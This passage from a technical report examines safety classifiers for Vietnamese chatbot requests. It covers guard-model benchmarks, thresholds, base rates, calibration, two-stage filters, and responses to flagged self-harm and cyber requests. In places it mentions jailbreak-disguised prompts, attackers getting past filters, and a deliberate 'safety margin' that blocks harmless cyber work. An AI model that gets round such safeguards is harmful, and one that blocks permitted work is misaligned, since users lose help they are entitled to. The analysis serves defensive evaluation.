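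The most interesting change is in the training objective. Meta adds to cross-entropy a penalty based on a quantity called energy:

$$E = -\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

If a classifier outputs 6 for "benign" and 0 for "malicious" on a harmless prompt, the energy is −6.0 and the softmax score for "benign" is 0.998. With outputs of 2 and 0, the energy is −2.1 and the score is 0.88. Both pairs classify the prompt correctly, but the penalty applies when a harmless prompt's energy is strongly negative, so it pushes the classifier towards the second pair. According to Meta, this stops the model from overfitting to the harmless examples in its training data. An overfitted model may treat any unfamiliar text as an attack.

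On Meta's private test set, which came from different sources than the training data, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and the new 86-million-parameter model caught 97.5%. ROC AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. Meta attributes the improvement to the new objective, but it also expanded the training data, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

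Prompt Guard 2 accepts up to 512 tokens. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a guide for developers, recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the pieces in parallel. Splitting suits Prompt Guard better than it suits an intent classifier, because an attempt to override instructions often fits into a sentence or two.

Meta tested both Llama Prompt Guard 2 models in eight languages, including Thai but not Vietnamese. It recommends further fine-tuning on an application's own prompts. MinhNghia tried this for Vietnamese with *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-vi*. The smaller model is a poor starting point for such work because its base encoder has no multilingual version.

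## Detection of harmful requests in Vietnamese

No published study appears to have tested PhoBERT as a filter for requests to chatbots. Developers have fine-tuned it to detect hate speech, emotional distress and spam in Vietnamese, and other researchers have tested multilingual guard models on Vietnamese requests. This work shows some of the problems a PhoBERT intent classifier would face and the scores it would have to beat.

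### How chat messages differ from news text

PhoBERT's training text came mostly from news articles, which follow standard spelling. People who type to a chatbot often don't.

Vietnamese uses accents to mark both vowels and tones, but many people leave them out when typing quickly, which makes different words look the same. "Ban sung" may stand for "bắn súng" (shooting, including the Olympic sport) or "bán súng" (selling guns). A human reader uses context to decide which is meant. A classifier trained on accented text may have learned only other meanings for the unaccented syllables, such as "fig" for "sung".

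Accents can cause problems for a classifier even when the user types them. A computer can store "ế" as one character or as a plain letter followed by two marks. The two forms look the same on screen, but a tokeniser may split them differently unless the software first converts all text to one form.

Abbreviations can make important words harder to detect. Many people write "ko" for "không", which means "not". If the encoder doesn't recognize the abbreviation, it may confuse a message from someone who does not want to live with one from someone who does. The abbreviation "mk" can mean either "mình" (a word for "I") or "mật khẩu" ("password").

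Vietnamese users also mix in English, especially when they write about computers. "Hack acc" means to hack an account, while "bị hack acc" means that someone has hacked the writer's account, because "bị" marks something bad that happens to a person. A filter trained on English would recognise "hack" in both and probably miss the word that distinguishes the victim from the attacker. PhoBERT should handle "bị", but it may split slang such as "acc" into uninformative pieces.

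Vietnamese forms of address can make it unclear who is in danger. Speakers usually refer to themselves and each other with family terms instead of fixed words for "I" and "you". "Em", literally "younger sibling", can mean the writer, the person addressed, or an actual younger brother or sister. A message about "em" having suicidal thoughts may come from the person at risk or from a worried relative, who need different replies. Tone is also hard to judge. "Mày", a blunt word for "you", is insulting to a stranger but normal between close friends, so a classifier trained on hate speech may treat it as hostile.

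*How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) cites ViSoBERT, an encoder for social-media text, and ViLexNorm, a dataset for converting informal spelling to standard spelling. A developer could start from ViSoBERT instead of PhoBERT, or train a program on ViLexNorm to correct the spelling before PhoBERT receives the text. Cleaning can also remove useful information. *SMTCE* (2022), a benchmark for Vietnamese social-media text, deleted numbers from three of its four datasets. This probably does little harm when the task is to recognise an emotion or a complaint, but in a request to a chatbot, the number may be a child's age or an amount of medicine.

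### PhoBERT on comments, emails and posts

Đào and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance on hate speech for their fine-tuned PhoBERT, but they tested it on comments split evenly between the classes. Scores on less balanced data can be low. BaoNhan's *bn newsbert ViHSD* describes a PhoBERT-style model fine-tuned on ViHSD, a set of Vietnamese comments labelled clean, offensive or hateful. Accuracy was 87%, but macro-F1, which gives all three labels equal weight, was only 59%. The model probably does well on the common clean comments and badly on the others. Across three training runs with different random seeds, accuracy stayed within 0.3 points, but macro-F1 ranged from 56% to 63%, so a single run is a poor guide to how well a classifier handles rare labels.

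Some Vietnamese systems mark the offensive words in a comment instead of labelling the whole comment. This can show a moderator why a comment was flagged, but it is little help in detecting harmful requests that are politely worded.

In *VNSED*, Nguyen and Ngo compared several methods of detecting spam on 6,008 labelled Vietnamese emails. PhoBERT had the highest recall (at least 93%), but a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, had the highest accuracy (89.77%). A developer with only a few thousand labelled requests should therefore test a simple classifier alongside PhoBERT.

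The closest PhoBERT model to a self-harm filter is the one by huyleit (2026), which sorts social-media posts into four categories. huyleit reports these scores on 2,441 test posts:

| Label | Test posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,200 | 84.4% | 88.1% | 86.2% | Publish |
| Venting with swear words | 339 | 62.5% | 48.7% | 54.7% | Publish with a warning |
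| Hate speech | 527 | 72.2% | 75.3% | 73.7% | Block or hide |
| Emotional crisis | 375 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 98.0% | Publish and offer psychological support |

A post that shows distress stays online and its author gets an offer of help, which is sensible. An operator could treat a disclosure of distress to a chatbot similarly, by passing the message on and adding support.

The scores for the crisis label are less convincing. The model found 367 of the 375 crisis posts and wrongly gave that label to only seven others, although distress is usually harder to recognise than insults. The test set's name describes a merger of ViHSD with an English self-harm dataset, which may explain the high scores. If the crisis posts are in English or translated from it, the model may have learned to recognise the language or style of one source. huyleit gives an example of a distressed post in Vietnamese, but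 no score for it.

The crisis label also raises the overall macro-F1 to 78.2%, from an average of 71.5% for the other three labels. huyleit compares the 78.2% with the 66.3% reported in the ViHSD paper, but more than half of the difference comes from the crisis label, which ViHSD does not have.

### Guard models on Vietnamese requests

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models, general chatbot models and commercial filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The benchmark has three subsets. The general subset contains 600 prompts per language from three English safety tests. Annotators corrected Google translations of the prompts and could make the wording ruder or more natural. For the "in-the-wild" subset, native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts about subjects such as local festivals and public figures. The content-generation subset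 asks a chatbot to encourage, explain or excuse behaviour that people in a country consider wrong. When annotators reached no clear majority on one of these prompts, they labelled it "sensitive", and the researchers counted it as safe.

The table shows results for prompts in Vietnamese. FPR is the false positive rate, and all figures are percentages.

| Filter | General F1 | General FPR | In-the-wild F1 | In-the-wild FPR | Content-generation F1 | Content-generation FPR |
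|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 81.2 | 12.4 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.8 | 7.6 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral, 8B | 83.2 | 35.1 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 0.5B | 80.9 | 28.3 | 81.8 | 0.5 | 42.2 | 57.3 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION-v4, 27B | 83.3 | 50.2 | 92.2 | 1.9 | 49.1 | 43.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 62.0 | 10.8 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.8 | 3.2 | 40.9 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
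| Azure AI Content Safety | 36.7 | 6.4 | 37.2 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 1.8 |

The general subset is the most relevant to self-harm, cyberattack and illegal instructions, because its prompts come from broad safety tests. On these prompts, the best guard models perform almost as well in Vietnamese as in English. Llama Guard 3's F1 was 84.1 in English, 81.2 in Vietnamese and 69.2 in Burmese. The commercial filters' F1 dropped more, from 68.1 in English to 56.8 in Vietnamese for OpenAI's and from 57.5 to 36.7 for Azure's.

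A classifier can have a high F1 and still raise many false alarms. Gemma-SEA-LION, a chatbot model trained on Southeast Asian text, had the highest F1 on general prompts in the table but flagged half of the harmless ones. At least half of the general prompts are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67 or more. A filter that blocked half of the harmless requests would be unusable on a live service, where most requests are harmless.

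The in-the-wild prompts were easier for the best models because their purpose is usually clear. A reference to a Vietnamese festival does not confuse a model much if the rest is plainly harmful. The content-generation prompts were harder, partly because the annotators disagreed about them. When the researchers left out the sensitive prompts, Gemma-SEA-LION's F1 in Vietnamese rose from 49.1 to 80.4 and PolyGuard-Ministral's from 46.8 to 71.2. These prompts concern customs, religion and false news more than crime or self-harm, so results on them are weak evidence of how well an intent classifier detects requests in those last two categories.

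### Azure's high ranking score and low F1

On the in-the-wild Vietnamese prompts, Azure's filter had an F1 of 37.2 and an AUPRC of 90.3. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. Like ROC AUC, it covers every threshold, whereas F1 depends on the one in use.

Azure flagged no harmless prompts, so its precision was 100% and its recall *R* follows from its F1:

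$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R} \quad\text{so}\quad R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1} = \frac{0.372}{1.628} \approx 0.23$$

Azure caught about 23% of the harmful prompts. The published scores are consistent with a test of 210 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, in which Azure would have flagged 48 of the harmful ones. Many of the other harmful prompts must have scored higher than the harmless ones without reaching the threshold.

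Lowering the threshold should therefore help, though probably less than an AUPRC of 90.3 suggests. Azure returns a severity grade instead of a fine-grained probability, so many prompts share the lowest grade. A common way to calculate AUPRC draws a straight line across ties, which gives the filter credit for distinctions it did not make. For example, Google's Model Armor flagged none of the benchmark's English chatbot answers about Vietnam, yet its AUPRC was 63.7. This method gives the same score to a filter that assigns every answer the same grade if 27% of the answers are harmful.

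With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a filter that gave every prompt the same grade would have an AUPRC of 75. If no harmless prompt received more than the lowest grade and a share *r* of the harmful ones did, the result would be

$$\text{AUPRC} = r + (1-r)\times\frac{1+0.5}{2} = 0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

An AUPRC of 0.903 gives an *r* of about 0.61. Under these assumptions, the lowest useful threshold would raise Azure's recall from 23% to 61% and its F1 to about 76, but Azure would still miss nearly four in ten harmful prompts.

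ShieldGemma has a similar mismatch, with an F1 of 56.2 and an AUPRC of 99.1 on the same prompts. Its scores are probabilities, so ties matter much less, and a lower threshold would probably catch nearly all the harmful prompts. Tasawong and colleagues found that F1 peaked at thresholds around 0.1 for both ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, well below the usual 0.5.

Lowering Azure's threshold would help less on the general subset, because it would catch more harmful prompts but also cause many more false alarms. Azure's F1 in Vietnamese was almost the same there, at 36.7, but it already flagged 6.4% of harmless prompts and its AUPRC was only 75.0.

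### SEALGuard

In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model for English and nine other languages, including Vietnamese. They started with SeaLLMs-v3, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot model for Southeast Asian languages. They insert each prompt into instructions that list categories of unsafe content, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe". Before further training, SeaLLMs-v3 caught only 15% of the unsafe prompts.

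The team adapted the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights **W** unchanged and trains a small correction to them:

$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{W} + \mathbf{A}\mathbf{B}$$

A 3,584 by 3,584 table **W** has about 12.8 million entries. **A**, with 3,584 rows and 8 columns, and **B**, with 8 rows and 3,584 columns, have only 57,344 entries together, less than half a percent of the number in **W**. The training fitted on two consumer graphics cards.

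The data began as 29,604 English prompts. Of these, 18,846 were safe prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, 8,959 were unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, and 1,799 were harmful requests that the researchers disguised with nine known jailbreak methods. They translated the prompts into the other nine languages with Google Translate and kept all translations of a prompt in the same split, so no test prompt appeared in the training data in another language. They used only 5% of the prompts for training and 90% for testing.

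Across all ten languages, SEALGuard had a recall of 97% and an F1 of 98%, while Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters had a recall of 49% and an F1 of about 64%. Shan and colleagues don't publish exact figures for Vietnamese alone, but their chart shows SEALGuard ahead of Llama Guard in every language, including Vietnamese.

SEALGuard's lead is probably smaller in practice. Its training and test prompts came from the same sources, and all the safe ones came from Alpaca, so it could score well by distinguishing Alpaca's style from BeaverTails'. Llama Guard had no such training. The disguised prompts also used the same nine methods in training and testing, so the results don't show how SEALGuard would handle a new one. Only 87 of the English originals cover self-harm.

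Language explains only part of Llama Guard's poor result. On the unsafe prompts without jailbreaks, its recall was 59% in English and 50% in the other languages, so the prompts or their labels may not fit Llama Guard's categories well. Tasawong and colleagues used translated prompts from different sources and found that it performed much better in Vietnamese.

Google Translate normally produces accented Vietnamese with standard spelling, so a classifier's high score on its output is weak evidence of how well it handles messages with missing accents, abbreviations or mixed English.

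### The Vietnamese version of Prompt Guard 2

MinhNghia reports an F1 of 0.993 on malicious prompts for a Vietnamese fine-tune of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. Like Meta's original, the fine-tune detects attempts to override instructions, so it would classify a politely worded harmful request as benign.

The validation and test results are suspiciously similar, with accuracy, precision, recall and F1 matching to every published digit. The figures imply that each set has 1,342 messages, with 635 attacks caught, eight missed and one false alarm. The ROC AUC and average loss differ slightly, so MinhNghia did not just copy one set of results. If the two sets were independent and the model had the same error rates on both, the error counts would match about 3% of the time. The match could be a coincidence, but the sets may also overlap or contain versions of the same messages.

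MinhNghia gives almost no information about the data, such as who wrote the messages, how varied they are or whether any harmless ones resemble attacks, so an F1 of 0.993 could mean that the model is very good or that the test is very easy. Operators should test the model on their own Vietnamese messages before using it.

### PhoBERT or a multilingual guard model

PhoBERT's main advantage is its small size. The base model is about a sixtieth the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, so it needs much less hardware. It also beat a multilingual encoder in Nguyen and Nguyen's tests, though none of them involved harmful text. PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual guard model with about 0.5 billion parameters, is closer to PhoBERT in size. It reached an F1 of 80.9 on the general Vietnamese prompts but flagged 28% of the harmless ones.

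Small encoders have had some success in Thai, another Southeast Asian language. In *ThaiSafetyBench*, Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTaV3-base on 46,893 pairs of prompts and chatbot answers to reproduce GPT-4.1's safety judgements cheaply. On the test pairs, the model had an accuracy of 84.4% and an F1, weighted by class size, of 84.9%. A classifier that called every answer safe would have an accuracy of about 79.5%, because that share of the pairs is labelled "safe", but a weighted F1 of only about 70%.

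This classifier judges answers, so it is only loosely comparable to a request filter. If a user asks for something harmful and the chatbot refuses, the classifier should label the result safe, whereas an intent classifier should flag the request. DeBERTaV3-base was built for English, so an encoder trained on Thai might do better, but Ukarapol and colleagues give no result for one.

Training on a region's text can help a model apply local norms. When Tasawong and colleagues told Gemma-SEA-LION to consider the relevant country's customs, its AUPRC on content-generation prompts in the regional languages rose by 7.3 points. The same instruction slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. PhoBERT's training on Vietnamese news might give it a similar advantage, but nobody appears to have tested this.

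PhoBERT also has a serious weakness as the only filter, because a user can write the same harmful request in English or Chinese, which most chatbots understand and PhoBERT does not. The operator would need to identify the language of each message and send those not in Vietnamese to a different filter. Language identification is unreliable when messages mix Vietnamese and English or leave out the accents. A multilingual guard model doesn't need this step.

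On present evidence, a multilingual guard model is the safer starting point for a Vietnamese service. PhoBERT could still be useful as a first stage that needs little compute, or where an operator cannot run a large model. The shortage of labelled Vietnamese requests need not prevent a first attempt at training it, since SEALGuard's training data came from only about 1,480 English originals and their translations. The test data matter more, because a PhoBERT classifier trained on translations needs to be tested on requests that Vietnamese speakers wrote themselves, including some without accents, and on harmless requests about the same subjects.

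## From a score to a decision to block

A classifier's score has no effect until the operator sets a threshold for flagging requests and decides what happens to flagged ones. The two decisions depend on each other, so an operator who refuses every flagged request needs a higher threshold than one who only adds a helpline number to the reply.

### Why the threshold with the best F1 misleads

Ahmed and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest F1:

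$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \frac{2\,P(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{P(\tau)+R(\tau)}$$

*P*(τ) and *R*(τ) are the precision and recall at threshold τ, and precision depends on the base rate of harmful prompts. About 51% of the prompts in Reflex-Guard's data are harmful, so the chosen threshold suits a service where about half of requests are harmful.

The table compares two thresholds for one classifier. The first row has the error rates that Ahmed and colleagues report for logistic regression, and the second has invented rates for a much stricter threshold.

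| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | F1 if half of requests are harmful | F1 if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94.7% | 5.4% | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The low threshold is clearly better on balanced data, but by the same measure it is almost useless on a service with few harmful requests. Suppose the service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

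| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 947 | 53 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 53,946 | 945,054 | 999,000 |
| Total | 54,893 | 945,107 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 54,893 flagged requests, 947 are harmful, a precision of 1.7%, so the filter stops 57 harmless requests for every harmful one. If the true false positive rate is nearer 8%, as Reflex-Guard's other figures imply, precision is 1.2%. To reach a precision of 50% without losing recall, the classifier could flag at most 947 of the 999,000 harmless requests, a false positive rate of about 0.095%.

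A small test can't confirm a rate that low. A rate of 0.095% would produce about two false alarms among the 2,000 harmless prompts in Reflex-Guard's test set, and chance could easily make that none or five. With 100,000 harmless requests, the expected number is 95, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth.

A high published precision may reflect the share of harmful requests in the test set more than the quality of the filter. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, reports a precision of 98.4% on 2,210 requests from WildJailbreak, with a recall of 94.4% and a false positive rate of 14.8%. These figures are consistent with a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.6%.

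Developers rarely publish base rates, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some for suicide and self-harm. It estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 1 in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a given week, about 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible planning or intent. Most of these messages are probably disclosures of distress and not harmful requests, but if a detector with Reflex-Guard's error rates were looking for any type of message this rare, fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct.

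OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false positives to get useful recall. Prevalence estimates also depend on the detector. If 0.05% of messages show the signs a detector looks for, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of only 0.05% would flag 0.095% of messages, nearly twice the true share. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

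Operators also need to know which harmless requests a false positive rate was measured on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about classifiers for Google's models, measures false positives separately on "hard negatives" (harmless text that is difficult to tell from harmful text) and on other harmless text. The rate on hard negatives is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is too high to use as an estimate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI gives a similar caution about its own difficult test sets.

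### Calibration and costs

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often requests are actually harmful. For example, 80% of the requests that score 0.8 should be harmful. To check this, the operator sorts labelled requests into groups by score and compares each group's average score with its share of harmful requests. If they differ, the operator can correct the scores with a simple function fitted on these requests. The correction usually leaves the ranking of requests unchanged, so it makes the scores easier to interpret without making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

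Calibration holds only for the mix of requests used to establish it. If a classifier is calibrated on data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, its score *s* has to be adjusted for the real base rate π:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

In this formula, *p* is the probability that the request is harmful on the live service. The results below are for a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

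| Score on balanced data | Probability of harm on the service |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

If Reflex-Guard's scores are calibrated on its balanced data, a request that just reaches the threshold of 0.25 has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being harmful. Blocking it could still make sense if the harm from letting it through were great enough. The operator should block a request when the expected cost of letting it through is greater than the expected cost of stopping it:

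$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

A threshold of 0.25 is therefore right only for an operator who considers missing a harmful request about 3,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may be reasonable for instructions that could kill many people, but hardly for a request to forge a parking permit. An operator who considers a miss 99 times as bad should block when the probability that a request is harmful reaches 1%, which corresponds to a score of about 0.91.

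The consequences of errors and the base rates differ between self-harm, cyberattack and illegal instructions, so each category needs its own threshold. Each also needs its own calibration, especially if the developer gave rare categories extra weight in training. Thresholds should also differ between services, because a service for security professionals will receive far more questions about cyberattacks than a homework helper will.

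The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers, so one category can have several thresholds. Because an unnecessary helpline banner is a minor annoyance, the operator can show one at a low score and withhold part of an answer only at a higher score.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers avoid estimating the base rate by adjusting the threshold until the classifier flags a fixed share, usually 0.1%, of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. This requires no labels. Because the 0.1% includes any correct flags, the false positive rate on similar conversations can't be much higher. The method doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier catches, so the researchers measure that separately, on attacks by people they paid to get past the filter.

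### Passing flagged requests to a slower model

Few classifiers achieve a false positive rate of 0.095% with a recall near 95%. An easier way to improve precision is to send everything the fast classifier flags to a slower, more accurate model that confirms or rejects each flag.

In the example, the first stage flags 947 harmful and 53,946 harmless requests. Suppose the second stage also flags 95% of those harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. About 900 harmful and 1,079 harmless requests remain, and precision rises from 1.7% to 45%. Recall falls from 94.7% to 90% because the second stage releases some harmful requests.

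*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of automated tools for testing computer systems for weaknesses, gives a general formula. Each stage has a likelihood ratio Λ, which is its recall divided by its false positive rate. If the stages make independent errors, their ratios multiply:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Omega\,\Lambda_1\Lambda_2}{1+\Omega\,\Lambda_1\Lambda_2}$$

Ω is the odds that a request is harmful before any check, here 1 to 999. The first stage has a ratio of 0.947/0.054, or about 17.5, and the second has a ratio of 0.95/0.02, or 47.5.

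The two stages' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the harmless requests that the first stage wrongly flags, such as the toxicologist's question and the novelist's poisoning scene, are more likely to mislead the second model too. A model that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary requests could wrongly flag 20% of these. The overlap increases if the two models share training data or an underlying model. *Agentic Security* describes this overlap with a parameter ρ, the share of the first stage's mistakes that the second repeats. The table applies this idea to the harmless requests in the example.

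| Share of mistakes repeated (ρ) | Harmless requests still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,079 | 45% |
| 1% | 1,608 | 36% |
| 5% | 3,722 | 19% |
| 10% | 6,366 | 12% |
| 50% | 27,512 | 3% |

Even a small overlap between the two stages' errors removes most of the gain, and at 100% overlap the second stage adds only delay. An operator should therefore measure the second stage's error rate on requests the first stage has flagged. Choosing two different kinds of classifier also helps. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the scores of a linear probe on the chatbot's internal activations and a separate fine-tuned classifier were less correlated than the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers. Combining the probe with a fine-tuned classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two fine-tuned ones, even though all three had similar training data.

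Anthropic ran its two-stage filter for weapons of mass destruction on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, as a trial that did not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which averages its own score with the probe's. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the requests that reached the second stage. Since the 0.05% includes correct flags, the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%, roughly half the rate that would give 50% precision in the example. However, weapons of mass destruction are a narrow subject, and self-harm or crime in general would probably be harder to separate from ordinary conversation.

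The paper contrasts the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for an earlier system. The improvement is smaller in the paper's own comparison. There, the team's version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final design's main advantages are its resistance to attack and its running cost, which is about a fortieth of that of the single large classifier it replaced. The paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

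Other systems use two thresholds. They pass requests that score below the lower one, block those above the upper one, and send only the uncertain cases in between to the slower model. The Gemini probes work this way, with a language model as the second stage. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, the uncertain range extends by an equal margin on either side of the threshold. For a category with a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 sends on scores from 0.10 to 0.20, whereas a margin of 0.15 sends on everything from 0 to 0.30, which takes up most of the running time. So the margin, like the threshold, has to be set for each category.

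This arrangement saves computation, but it may not reduce false alarms. CT0's fast mode, which takes 8 milliseconds, caught 264 of 300 harmful requests (88%) and wrongly flagged 13 of 210 harmless ones (6.2%). When scores between 0.3 and 0.7 went to a slower mode of the same model, recall on the full test set was 94.4%, but the false positive rate was 14.8%. The slower mode alone had the same false positive rate and a recall of 96.7% on the smaller set. The second stage caught more harmful requests but also flagged more harmless ones. Requests above the upper threshold also receive no second check, and when harmful requests are rare, many of those above the threshold are harmless.

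### Six responses to a flag

Refusal is the simplest response to a flagged request, but it is the worst one when the flag is wrong, because the user gets nothing. It suits requests that are clearly harmful and have almost no legitimate use.

Instead of blocking a request, a chatbot can answer in general terms and leave out the details that would let someone carry out a harmful act. That is often enough for a user with a harmless purpose but gives little help to someone with a harmful one. This approach depends on the chatbot's judgement, which a disguised request may have misled.

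The operator can also pass the request to a model with fewer dangerous abilities or stricter safeguards. If the classifier flags a harmless request, the user then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the operator can set a lower threshold.

Verification supplies information that isn't in the text, such as the user's employer and profession. It takes time and requires people to give up their anonymity. It also can't show that a verified user has an honest purpose on a particular day.

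Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, but their time is limited. At one minute per request, they would need about 915 hours to review the 54,893 requests flagged by the first stage in the example, compared with 33 hours for the 1,979 that remain after the second stage. Without the second stage, they would also read 57 harmless private messages for every harmful one. Human review is better suited to decisions about accounts than to urgent messages.

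Crisis support, such as a helpline number or a link to a trained counsellor, can accompany any of the other responses, including a full answer.

### Self-harm

When someone discloses distress, the best response is to keep talking and offer crisis support. A person who tells a chatbot about thoughts of suicide may not have told anyone else, and a refusal could feel like a rejection. A refusal doesn't make them any safer, and it may send them to a website or chatbot with fewer safeguards. When the base rate is low, most flags will be wrong, so refusals would also turn away many people who are grieving, researching the subject or worried about a friend.

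The argument for ending the conversation is that the chatbot may handle it badly. In tests by Anthropic from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. The scenarios were difficult, but a failure could be fatal. An operator such as a bank, whose chatbot isn't prepared for these conversations, therefore has good reason to keep the reply short and direct the person to human help, but not to send a standard refusal.

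When someone asks for a method of self-harm, the chatbot should withhold it whatever reason they give, but refuse only that part of the request and keep talking to them. If a user wants to push someone else towards self-harm, the chatbot should refuse, and human review of the account may also be appropriate.

Both large developers broadly follow this approach. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai conversations that detects possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner directs the user to helplines through ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. According to another Anthropic document on its safeguards, the banner also appears for people who want advice on helping someone else in distress. Triggers this broad would be unacceptable for a refusal but do little harm when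 they only show a banner. Anthropic also offers some users a digital safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through moments when suicidal thoughts come up.

Anthropic gives no recall or false positive rate for this classifier. It reports that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of harmless requests on the subject, but that figure covers the chatbots' own refusals. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when its testers signalled a crisis and kept to that response when they tried to change the subject. The testers were acting, so the result doesn't show how often the system misses people who hint at distress less clearly.

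OpenAI has added access to crisis hotlines and moves sensitive conversations to safer models. Some go to its reasoning models, which apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to company statements in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI rated GPT-5's answers as compliant with its guidelines in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who judged such answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI gives no precision or recall for the detector. Both companies report how their chatbots respond, not what happened to users afterwards, so the argument against refusal is based more on clinical judgement than on measured outcomes.

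### Cyberattack

A more restricted model is a better default for doubtful cyber requests, because the danger depends heavily on the model's skill. If a weaker model that is already public can find the same flaw, its answer gives an attacker little new but still helps a defender. Developers send flagged cyber requests to a less capable model, whereas OpenAI sends people in distress to a more careful one. A weaker model would offer no protection in a self-harm conversation, since giving dangerous advice there takes little skill.

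Anthropic sorts cyber requests to its Fable 5 model into four groups. Its classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk activities that defenders also carry out, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests, although Anthropic expects many to pass. Requests in the fourth group, such as debugging and installing security updates, should pass, so a block there is probably a mistake. The classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware or other cyber element, so an operator concerned about fraud needs another filter.

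Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". The margin is in effect a low blocking threshold, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as much larger than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, but gives no rate. Users receive a notice when a request is flagged, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

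Newer models use a similar system. Flagged cyber requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning are blocked outright. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Cybersecurity is not one of them, which suggests that legitimate cyber requests are blocked more often than those in the charged categories. Users have also complained about blocked legitimate work, including with Opus 4.7, as reported in SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, but complaints can't establish a rate.

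OpenAI has a similar arrangement. According to its *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and the company expects this to affect "a very small portion" of traffic. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI limits the most advanced cyber features of its later Astra model to a small group of testers.

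Verification should help most in this category, because defenders and attackers can send identical requests. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers approved security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks. Applicants describe their work and prove who they are, and Anthropic aims to decide or ask for more information within seven business days. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level. By default, the programme requires human review of automated safety flags. Approval covers an organisation's own systems, and work on customers' systems needs a separate application. These rules leave out some honest users, such as a student who wants to practise on a test machine tonight, so the fallback model is still necessary.

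### Illegal instructions

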